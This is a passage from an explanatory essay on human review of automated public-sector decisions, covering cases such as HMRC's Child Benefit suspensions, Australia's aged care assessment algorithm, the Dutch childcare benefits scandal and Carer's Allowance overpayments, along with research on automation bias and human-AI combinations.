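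| Factor | Winter Energy Payment | Paperwork backlog |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 law | Direct cause, because it lacked an exemption | Created the extra work |
| Unprocessed forms | Not identified as a cause | Direct cause |
| Automation | Applied the law as written | Stopped payments at the deadline |

The ministry's findings don't name automation as a cause, and nothing published so far shows that a program misapplied a rule. But automation probably made the backlog more harmful. Work and Income's *Confirming your circumstances*, the official guidance for clients, warns that payments "will automatically stop on the due date". That deadline applied even if a client's form was still waiting to be processed. Expecting a program to process most forms may also have encouraged the ministry to plan for too few staff.

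Politicians and unions have offered other explanations. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the Public Service Association, a trade union, blames job cuts and a law that Parliament passed in a hurry. It treats automation mainly as a future risk. Louise Upston, the minister responsible, says officials left out the winter exemption long before the bill reached Parliament, according to the Otago Daily Times' *'I accept responsibility'*. If so, more time in Parliament wouldn't necessarily have prevented the first problem, although someone there might have noticed the omission.

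### Why agencies suspend first, and what they could do instead

The main argument for suspending payments first is that overpaid money can be hard to recover. If a family has moved abroad, HMRC may have no British wages or benefits from which to collect it. Even when announcing that HMRC would stop suspending claims at the outset, a minister stressed "the need to protect against losses to the taxpayer", as Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* records. HMRC also told the auditors that immediate suspension was its usual approach in similar small exercises and that the law allowed it when eligibility was in doubt.

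The strength of this argument depends on how often the flags are right. Suppose HMRC flags 100 claims worth £45 a week each, close to the 2026-27 rate for two children, and takes four weeks to investigate. Suppose also that about 60 of the 100 families are entitled to the money, as in the first rollout. A payroll check would clear 22 of those 60.

| What HMRC does during the enquiry | Withheld from entitled families | Paid to ineligible claimants |
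|---|---|---|
| Suspends every claim | £10,800 | £0 |
| Checks payroll records, then suspends the rest | £6,840 | £0 |
| Pays everyone half | £5,400 | £3,600 |
| Gives four weeks' notice and keeps paying | £0 | £7,200 |

At this level of precision, suspending payments immediately withholds more money from entitled families than it saves. If 61% of the flags were right, as in the pilot, suspension would save £10,980 and withhold £7,020 from entitled families. HMRC therefore had a reasonable argument from the pilot for suspending first, but the pilot's precision depended on a payroll check that HMRC then removed.

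The two columns measure different kinds of loss. Entitled families eventually get their money back, while HMRC may never recover what it pays to someone abroad. But arrears don't cover an overdraft fee or undo weeks of worry. The total at stake for HMRC was also fairly small. Even if all 9,010 ineligible claimants had two children and HMRC recovered nothing, a month's notice would have cost about £1.8 million, compared with the £60 million HMRC estimates the first rollout saved.

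Checking a second data source is the cheapest improvement, because it spares people a wrongly stopped payment without making the agency pay for longer. But it helps only people the second database covers, and payroll records leave out the self-employed and parents who stay at home with young children. Partial payment helps everyone somewhat, but Child Benefit depends on whether a family lives in Britain, so half the usual amount is wrong for every family. Partial payment would make more sense where an agency doubts one part of an award, such as help with housing costs, and can keep paying the rest.

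HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with better data and advance notice for claimants. It now checks payroll records first, uses ferry and Channel Tunnel data as well as flight data, and leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland. Claimants have a month to reply to HMRC's letter. If they don't, HMRC suspends the payment and gives them another month before deciding. The suspension also serves as a warning to people who missed the letter, since they are likely to notice that the money hasn't arrived.

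The new process has grown slowly. HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week at first and 100 a week from the second half of April. At 100 a week, HMRC would need more than four years to open as many cases as it did in three months of 2025. It plans to expand the scheme as it brings in experienced staff, and still expects roughly the same savings over five years.

New Zealand's experience suggests that, for a notice period to work, payments must also continue for people who return their forms on time. Some people there lost their payments even though they had met the deadline. To prevent this, the ministry could have had its program record when each form arrived and keep paying until someone had read it.

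## When a person signs off but does not check

An official can take part in a decision without checking it. When HMRC suspended Child Benefit payments in 2025, its staff made each suspension personally, but they hadn't looked for evidence that the family was living in Britain. Some agencies want only a signature. Others want a check but don't give their staff what they need to carry one out, so the review is still nominal.

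Suppose an official has to approve Ruth Mercer's £300 debt, which exists only because her employer's software filed one payment twice. An official with 48 seconds for the case won't open the file. One who sees the debt but not the tax entries behind it can't notice the duplicate. One who notices the duplicate but can't ask for a payslip may suspect an error but can't prove it. Even an official with proof may find that the software has no option for rejecting a debt, or that each rejection requires a written report to a manager. Any one of these obstacles could be enough for Ruth to receive a demand that an official has approved.

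Automation bias is a separate problem because it can affect even officials who have the time, evidence and power to disagree with a computer. An agency can provide all three by changing the job, but it is harder to change how much officials trust the computer.

### Too little time for each case

Public agencies rarely publish how long their reviewers spend on a case. One of the few known figures comes from a private company, the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's software flagged claims where the treatment wasn't on a list of approved procedures for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process helped it pay for routine treatment faster. But nobody can read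 a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures can't have reflected a medical judgment about each patient.

The evidence from public services is thinner. In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026), two former assessors of older Australians described corner-cutting, poor training and unrealistic expectations about how many people they could assess. Interviews were also moving to phone or video. The accounts of two people who left their jobs can't establish what a typical workload is. But a phone interview saves time partly by leaving out evidence, since the assessor can't watch someone try to get out of a chair.

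### No reasons for the flag

From 2013, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud. Staff manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), these staff received no information about why an application had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

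A data match gives an official something specific to test, such as a £600 gap in March. With an unexplained score, the official can only search the whole file, and many files contain some small fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. In the Dutch system, the benefits office often reclaimed a family's entire benefit for the year over a small fault. An official who found such a fault might reasonably have thought the model was right about the family, even though a similar search of a low-scoring file might have found just as much.

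Officials who didn't know the reasons for a score couldn't object to them. A reviewer who saw that nationality had raised the score could have questioned whether the model should use it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority later ruled that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

The model was only one cause of the wider scandal, which led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. Officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of them after investigations into childcare agencies, and for years the courts accepted the harsh recovery rules. It is unclear how many families first came under suspicion because of a high score. The case is good evidence that an agency can have a person review a score while withholding the information needed to question it, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from withholding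 that information.

### No new evidence

Two officials worked in turn on Deanna Amato's Robodebt without her payroll records, and neither discovered that the averaged earnings were wrong. Someone who rechecks the same inputs can find an arithmetic error or a wrong date, but if an input is false, the calculation will still look correct.

Out-of-date records could lead a caseworker to approve a wrong decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch municipality use when deciding who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies written legal rules and doesn't use machine learning. The researchers held workshops and interviews with eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups. An ombudsman's employee pointed out that a check against official records could fail because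 the records were old. In the scenario the researchers built from this, a caseworker trusts the result because the software merely "implements the law", and turns away someone who is eligible.

Nobody in the study observed this scenario, but if it occurred, a careful reader of Avola's output would probably miss the error, because the software would have applied the right rule correctly to outdated information. To catch it, the caseworker would have to ask the applicant what had changed.

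### No power to change the result

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool became mandatory on 1 November 2025 for older people who want government-funded care at home. An assessor interviews the person about their health, mobility and circumstances, using some of the 11 clinical questionnaires built into the tool. One algorithm then assigns a funding level and another sets the person's priority in the queue. *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, meaning that it applies fixed rules.

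The eight funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. If the algorithm places someone one level too low, the assessor can't correct the level, and that person loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reported that guidance from May 2025 originally allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results. By October the department had restricted this power. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include a message telling assessors not to use the override to change a person's ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. They could still use it to recommend certain short-term programmes or residential care.

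According to an internal email from the same month, officials called assessment delegates formally decide the funding level. But the law requires them to follow set rules, which in practice the algorithm applies to the assessor's answers, so delegates have no power to change the decisions they sign.

#### What the assessor still contributes

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" and relies on it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). He was right about the assessor's interview, which is real work and produces evidence that no database holds. But his critics were asking who could correct the algorithm's result, and his answer addressed only the information going into it.

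The department later let assessors reopen and amend completed assessments. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that experts called this a workaround because assessors still couldn't overrule the result. Editing helps if someone ticked the wrong box, but if every answer is accurate and the formula gives one too little weight, the assessor can raise the funding only by recording something untrue.

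The restriction also puts assessors in an unfair position. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* describes how the department blamed assessors for inappropriate results that it had forbidden them to correct.

#### The argument for consistency

The department restricted overrides mainly for consistency. Two assessors might give the same person different funding levels, and a confident family might talk an assessor into a higher one. A fixed formula gives the same level for the same answers. The department also points out that it built the algorithm using data from more than 22,000 assessments.

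This is a serious argument, but it depends on the formula being sound and on assessors answering the questions in similar ways. The developers based the formula on experts' estimates of how much support people needed. According to the Hindustan Times article, they had no published evidence on whether people who received that support then did well. Some parts of the tool also had little data behind them. In the 2023 trial, assessors used the depression questionnaire and two incontinence questionnaires in under 3% of cases each (fewer than about 660 people), probably because most people didn't meet the criteria for them.

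Taylor Fry, a consulting firm that reviewed the trial data for the department, considered it important that a person might still make the final funding decision. It advised running such a system for a time without letting it determine funding. The firm's scope did not include whether the tool performed well enough to remove the human decision-maker, so its review gave the department no support for removing the override.

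In a report of 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman wrote that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness and consistency, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department hadn't verified that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. If assessors differ in how well they judge someone's memory or mobility, the formula will turn those differences into different amounts of money.

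#### What the requests for review show

Between November 2025 and June 2026, 989 people asked for a review of the tool's decisions, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024-25, according to HelloCare (2026). That is about nine times as many a month. Some of the increase could be due to a new law and a new programme, as well as wrong results.

Reported outcomes vary widely. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, department official Greg Pugh told a parliamentary committee that officials had finalised 181 of about 800 requests and changed the decision in 24 of those 181 (13%). The Aged Care Guide gives a later breakdown of the 989 requests.

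| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for, presumably still open | 448 |

Reviewers changed the decision in 59% of the cases where they either affirmed or altered it, but in only 24% of all requests that had an outcome. Pugh's 13% may have been lower partly because his 181 finalised cases included withdrawn and invalid requests. These are all reversal rates, so none measures the tool's error rate.

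Ageing Australia, an industry body, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results by July, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Ombudsman's report describes a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite her considerable needs. But SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* notes that the Ombudsman didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right. The evidence is strong that assessors can't fix a wrong result, but how often the results are wrong is unknown.

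#### The attempt to restore the override

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to let assessors overturn the tool's results. The Greens, the conservative Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored it, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reports that the governing Labor party voted against it, but that Rae promised human oversight of contested decisions. The government then let assessors refer a wrong result to the department, but the Ombudsman thought this might not be enough.

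The Ombudsman called the department's implementation "unreasonable" and recommended changing the law. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), and an independent review of the assessments should follow in the first half of that year. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that a Senate committee was still urging an immediate change to the law in November 2026, so the July bill had evidently not taken effect.

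### A cost for disagreeing

In 2014 Polish job centres began using a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change a person's profile, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100. In an article for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated systems, Jędrzej Niklas (2019) attributes this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. The low rate alone doesn't prove that clerks were afraid to disagree, since they may have thought most profiles were right. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the government scrapped it the following year.

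A legal adviser in the Avola study similarly suggested that caseworkers might be short of time and might have to write a justification whenever they departed from the tool's advice, with quality assurance staff checking whether it was good enough. The researchers didn't establish that the job worked that way.

An agency has good reason to ask officials for a written justification when they reject an automated result, because they can override a correct one out of carelessness or prejudice. This becomes a problem when only disagreement requires extra work. Suppose an official has an eight-hour day and a target of 40 cases, and that approving the system's result takes five minutes while rejecting it takes 40. The official can reject at most eight results and still meet the target, even if 15 are wrong. The agency could reduce this pressure by counting each rejection as several cases toward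 the target, or by asking officials to justify a random sample of their approvals too.

There is experimental evidence that extra work discourages people from correcting errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check suggestions from an AI system in a data-labelling task. Participants who were required to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. They weren't public officials and nobody's income depended on their answers, so the size of the effect might be quite different in a benefits office.

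### Experiments with officials and other professionals

Better working conditions would achieve little if automation bias were universal. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for this bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers after reading a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, to see whether people deferred more to the algorithm.

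They found no sign of this among the 605 participants in the first experiment, the 904 in the second or the 1,345 civil servants in the third. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched an ethnic stereotype, whoever had made it. The civil servants were not, and the researchers suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

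These results are reassuring only about whether people trust algorithms more than experts. Someone who believed every prediction from either source would show no automation bias on this measure. An official who accepts a wrong flag can still harm the claimant, even if the official's reasons for accepting it have nothing to do with computers.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied real decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse decide whether to send an investigator. A statistical model shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared how staff had responded to accurate and inaccurate scores.

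Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, so they could compare the score with other evidence. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and the faults were accidental. Staff might have done worse with a model that was wrong in a consistent and plausible way.

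*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI systems. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow both, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, though participants' own prejudices still had some effect. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers also found that people needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

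The Allegheny staff and the European professionals faced different kinds of error. A reviewer can see within a single case that a score doesn't fit the family. Discrimination may be visible only across hundreds of cases, because each rejected applicant has some weakness that could explain the rejection. More time with one file would help a reviewer catch an ill-fitting score but might not help them detect discrimination.

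### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to supervise government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, while others require officials to keep their discretion or be meaningfully involved. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require. They find it hard to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and they sometimes override it when it is right.

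He then argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than useless. An agency that promises human review can more easily adopt a flawed or controversial tool, because the promise reassures the public and legislators. If the tool harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved the result, and nobody has to fix the tool.

Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine both before the agency was allowed to go ahead. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should let software decide alone. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) summarises the underlying objection as being to policies that assume reviewers have abilities nobody has tested.

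The usual reply is that review fails when agencies set it up badly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective review. The reviewer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on a judgment, and intentions that fit the role. The Dutch officials lacked information, and Australia's assessors lack power. The Allegheny staff had a fair amount of both, and they caught errors.

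The reply is convincing for errors within a single case, but an agency can claim to meet all four conditions without doing so, which is largely Green's point. Even a reviewer who does meet them sees only one file at a time, so the agency also needs someone to look for patterns across decisions.

The two sides agree that a signature isn't enough, but they differ on what to assume when nobody has tested a review. For an agency that wants to introduce a new tool, Green's assumption that the review will fail is safer, because the agency can test the review first. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings that staff had a part in were reversed, which shows how badly an untested review can perform. But an agency that wants to remove existing investigators also needs evidence that the system works without them. The Australian department apparently didn't have that evidence when it restricted the override.

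### How to tell whether a review is real

An agency can test its own reviews, though many don't collect the necessary figures. In its impact assessment, the Dutch municipality answered a question about how it measured Avola's errors by saying that error happens but is "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", which it could not know without counting some errors.

The most common measure is the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change. A rate close to zero over thousands of cases is a reason to investigate, but a good review and a very bad one can produce the same rate. In this invented example, two agencies each review 1,000 outputs and never change a correct one.

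| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are wrong | 20 | 400 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers correct | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 0 | 380 |

The override rate also misses corrections that staff make indirectly. If an Australian assessor reopens a form and changes an answer until the funding looks right, the records will show an edit and no override.

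It also leaves out every case that never reaches a reviewer. Yorke used eight versions of a set-up based on GPT-4o, a large language model, to sort 1,200 questions asked in the British Parliament by topic. All eight flagged answers with a confidence score below 0.99 for human review, though no person reviewed them. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, or roughly 11 to 490 questions, even though the versions were almost equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%. Sorting questions isn't like deciding a benefit claim, but the experiment shows that a technical choice can almost eliminate human review while the written policy stays the same.

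If an agency uses a second model as the reviewer instead, the second model may miss the first one's mistakes, because versions of one model can share them. On 191 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight versions gave the same answer and disagreed with the human coders. Agreement between versions is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

The time officials spend on each case can show that they are reviewing too fast to check anything properly, but an average can hide this. If an official spends 30 seconds on each of 95 cases and an hour on each of the other five, the average is about three and a half minutes. The agency should publish the median and the share of cases that took less than a minute. Even a long review may involve no checking if the official spends the time copying figures between screens or waiting for software to load.

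Another useful measure is how often the reviewer obtains evidence that the system didn't have, such as a payslip, an employer's answer or the claimant's explanation. This measure would have exposed the Robodebt officials who averaged earnings without requesting payroll records. But an agency can raise the figure by demanding documents from everyone, as HMRC did with its 14-page letter, which burdens claimants and doesn't ensure that officials read the replies. A low figure is also reasonable if the file already contains the answer. So the agency also needs to check how often new evidence changed the result, and whether staff asked for it in the cases that later proved wrong.

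The most direct way to test whether reviewers check cases is to plant errors. The agency adds invented cases to the queue, some with a mistake such as a duplicated payment, and counts how many of the mistakes reviewers find. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of bags. Some of the invented cases must be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would find every error. The agency must also remove the invented cases before they lead to a letter or a payment.

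A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they find nine of ten planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 60% to 98%. If they find 45 of 50, the range narrows to about 79% to 96%. Reviewers may also recognise the invented files or work more carefully during a test, so the result probably overstates how well they do on an ordinary day.

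The test also covers only mistakes that its designers thought of. An agency that had never noticed the problem with ferry journeys wouldn't plant a file about a family who came home by ferry. To look for discrimination, the agency could plant pairs of files that are identical except for the applicant's nationality or sex, and send them to different reviewers. One pair would reveal little, but a few hundred could show whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation or pass it on.

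## What manual review costs, and which decisions can do without it

A proper review takes an official's time and makes someone else wait. A person who has applied for a benefit may have no income until an official opens the file. A person the agency is overpaying goes further into debt each week the flagged case waits for review. An agency has to weigh these delays against the harm of deciding without human review.

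### The case for automation

The New Zealand Government (2026) argued for automating more benefit decisions when a bill allowing it passed its final vote in May. Louise Upston, the minister responsible, said the Ministry of Social Development makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward, and that unnecessary manual processing and duplicated work delay them. Under the new law, a program will make the decisions that need no discretion, and case managers will spend the time saved helping people find work. Upston also expected more consistent decisions, fewer errors and less "unnecessary debt". The government added that automated decision-making is not generative AI.

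Consistency is the most likely of these promises to be kept. The others are predictions, and the statement includes no figures for how often staff make mistakes now or how many hours a program would save.

The ministry had made a similar promise in the explanatory note to the 2025 bill on yearly reviews, which said automated decisions would free up frontline staff, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some* (2026). Staff then fell behind because far more clients than expected reported changes. The Otago Daily Times reports that automatic emails warning people their payments would stop made the delays worse, because worried clients got in touch. In August the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, still defended automation as a way to free staff for people with "more complex needs" (Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits*). He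 may prove right over several years, but automation saves time only if most cases are as simple as its designers assumed.

### Mistakes in manual decisions

Officials make clerical errors that a program wouldn't. Britain's Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after a disabled person, still depends heavily on manual work. The government-commissioned *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) describes staff copying information by hand between computer systems that don't connect. The main one dates from 1997. Staff also had to manually register each new claim for earnings checks. If they forgot, the Department for Work and Pensions received no flags about that carer's pay. The department added a reminder in October 2024.

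Carers can deduct certain work expenses from their earnings, and the law allows officials to average out fluctuating pay. Sayce also found that officials made inconsistent decisions on both, so two carers with identical payslips could get different answers.

A program would have treated those two carers alike, but it might have treated both wrongly, because for ten years DWP's guidance on averaging earnings didn't match the law. DWP created debts by refusing to average earnings when the law allowed it, which was the reverse of Robodebt's mistake.

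Nobody knows how common these errors were, and Sayce couldn't get the figures from DWP. The National Audit Office's *Carer’s Allowance* (2024) puts total overpayments at 5.2% of spending on the benefit in 2023-24, with official error accounting for 0.1% of spending. That would make clerical slips a minor cost, but the estimate comes from a sample of claims in 2019 and presumably counts a decision as correct if the official followed the faulty guidance.

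### Carer's Allowance flags that waited for staff

Delay did more visible damage in Carer's Allowance. HMRC tells DWP what employers pay, and a matching service flags carers who seem to earn too much to qualify. A program discards the flags that can't matter, such as those for people with no current claim, and ranks the rest by priority for staff to investigate. In 2022-23, staff investigated 50,000 of 107,500 cases (47%) and found or prevented an overpayment in 12,600, a quarter of those they investigated. Between 2016 and 2018, under earlier matching systems, staff followed up only 12% of the cases worth investigating, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into overpayments of Carer's Allowance*.

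Delays in contacting carers about overpayments are unusually expensive in Carer's Allowance because a carer who earns even a penny over the weekly limit loses the whole payment for that week. In 2024-25, the limit was £151 after deductions and the benefit was £81.90 a week. Suppose a carer earned £156 a week after deductions. She would owe £327.60 if DWP contacted her after four weeks and £4,258.80 if it took a year, by which time she would have earned a total of £260 over the limit.

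Many carers were in Helen's position. Sayce found that one in five carers who also did paid work between 2019 and 2024 had an overpayment linked to earnings. This counts only the overpayments DWP detected. The number of people in debt for any Carer's Allowance overpayment rose from 80,169 in 2018-19 to 136,730 in 2023-24, and the total they owed rose from £150.2 million to £251.7 million. DWP often added a £50 penalty for negligence, even though the rules were so unclear that carers couldn't tell what to report.

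A case could sit unopened in the queue for years. DWP's system deleted a flag after 187 days if nobody had opened it, but if another flag arrived for the same carer in that time, the system added it to the first and restarted the clock. So a carer who was slightly over the limit every month could stay in the queue indefinitely without reaching the top. Sayce heard of one flag that had been there for more than five years. When an official opened a case, they checked the carer's earnings back to 2019, so the first contact could come with a demand covering several years.

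Many people in Australia avoided a false debt because Centrelink left some discrepancies uninvestigated before Robodebt. In Britain, real debts grew while flags went unreviewed. Both effects are likely in any system with too few investigators, and which is larger depends on whether the overpayment is continuing. Centrelink was looking at past years, so waiting didn't add to anyone's debt.

#### Why half the flags went unopened

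DWP could have afforded to investigate more of the flagged cases. Government auditors found that it had set staffing to meet a savings target, which it could do by investigating about half of them. In 2022-23 the investigations took the equivalent of 64 full-time staff and cost £2.17 million, or about £43 a case. At that rate, investigating the remaining 57,400 cases would have cost another £2.5 million. DWP estimated that it saved almost £16 for every £1 it spent on these investigations in 2023-24.

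DWP's algorithm was supposed to put the most productive cases first. When staff worked further down its list in 2024-25, raising the share they processed to 76%, they found or prevented overpayments about as often as before. Sayce takes this as a sign that the ranking hadn't worked. The algorithm ranked cases by how often a carer was paid and what had triggered the flag, but not by how far the pay exceeded the limit.

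Faster work seems to have helped reduce overpayments. Staff investigated 9% of available cases in 2018-19 and around half from 2020-21 onwards. The average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019-20 to £988 in 2023-24, and the share above £3,000 fell from 13.3% to 5.7%. According to Carers UK, a charity, DWP credits the matching service with reducing the benefit's fraud and error rate from 5.2% in 2020 to 3.9% in 2025.

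#### Sending a warning instead of a debt

Issuing debts automatically would have ended the queue but created many false debts. HMRC's figures show pay before expenses, so a program would have billed carers whose deductible costs brought them under the limit. It would also have billed some people twice, because DWP had already dealt with the overpayment in some cases that staff closed. The HMRC data didn't include everything the rule depends on, though Sayce found no evidence that they were wrong.

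A program could safely send a warning, though. Between July and September 2024, DWP texted carers when a flag suggested they had gone over the limit. It sent over 3,500 messages, received nearly 2,000 replies and identified some 2,500 overpayments. DWP considered the trial resource-intensive and inefficient, presumably because staff still had to deal with the replies. But for someone like Helen, a text in the first week could stop a debt at £81.90. The message would have to say she *may* be over the limit, since DWP wouldn't yet know about her expenses.

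#### What the government did next

The government funded DWP to investigate every new flag from 2025-26 and clear the backlog. It also accepted 38 of the review's 40 recommendations in full or in part. In April 2026 it began reassessing debts that officials may have calculated under the faulty guidance in force from April 2015 to September 2025. The ministerial statement *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (UK Parliament, 2026) forecasts that staff will review over 200,000 cases and reduce, cancel or refund debts for around 25,000 carers.

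The exercise has a budget of £75 million over three years. That is about £375 per case and £3,000 for each carer DWP expects to help. The cost per case is nearly nine times what DWP spent investigating each flag in 2022-23. DWP no longer holds the records for some older cases, so those carers will have to apply through an online form. A minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026) shows that people were still waiting for results in October 2026.

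The Budget later that month announced a change to the rule itself. Lanyon (2026) reports in *End to carer's allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026* that from 2030-31 carers in England and Wales will lose £1 of benefit for each £1 they earn over the limit. Under that rule Helen would owe £260 after a year, so officials' delays will be much less harmful even though the change won't shorten them.

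### Whether adding a person improves accuracy

People who favour automation can also cite experiments in which adding a person made the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

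The researchers compared the results using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). This second gap was slightly larger in tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), which made up about 85% of the results.

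When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered its performance (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both effects with the same design and the same AI accuracy.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

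Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. Participants who could barely tell real reviews from fake ones couldn't tell when the AI was wrong either.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) later found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples, so individual figures may be wrong. Still, the two analyses agree, which is a good reason to take the finding seriously.

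#### Why an investigation is different

In the hotel experiment, participants judged the same reviews as the AI and couldn't ring the hotel to ask whether a guest had stayed there. An investigator can get new evidence, such as the payroll records that settled Deanna Amato's case.

The experiments are therefore most relevant to officials who recheck a program's work using the same records. For example, when benefit rates go up each year, a program raises every award by the new percentage. An official who redid the sums by hand would mostly add mistakes. The findings also give an agency a reason to drop nominal reviews, as long as it doesn't treat the program's output as if someone had investigated the case.

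Two other differences limit what the experiments can show about benefit decisions. The 2026 analysis excluded rule-based systems, which issue most automated debts. Accuracy scores also usually weight every mistake equally, although a wrong refusal can leave someone without rent money, while a wrong approval may cost the agency a few weeks' benefit.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend something close to the flag design. In most of the experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person had the final word. The researchers thought results might improve if each did the parts they were good at, but in 2024 only three experiments had tried this. By 2026 there were enough to show that dividing the work was associated with better results, though the comparison was exploratory and something else about those experiments may explain the difference.

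### Letting a system approve but not refuse

In one-way automation, the system may approve a case but only a person may refuse it. DWP's model for Universal Credit advances appears to work like this. The arrangement saves staff time on easy cases, and its mistakes mostly cost the agency money instead of leaving claimants without money.

#### Canada's visitor visas

Canada's immigration department began sorting visitor visa applications this way in 2018, first for applicants in China and India and from 2022 for everyone applying from abroad. The system uses rules that experienced officers wrote and others that machine learning derived from past decisions. If an application looks routine, the system finds the applicant eligible. An officer then checks for problems such as a criminal record and makes the final decision. Officers fully assess all other applications. The department says the system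 never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

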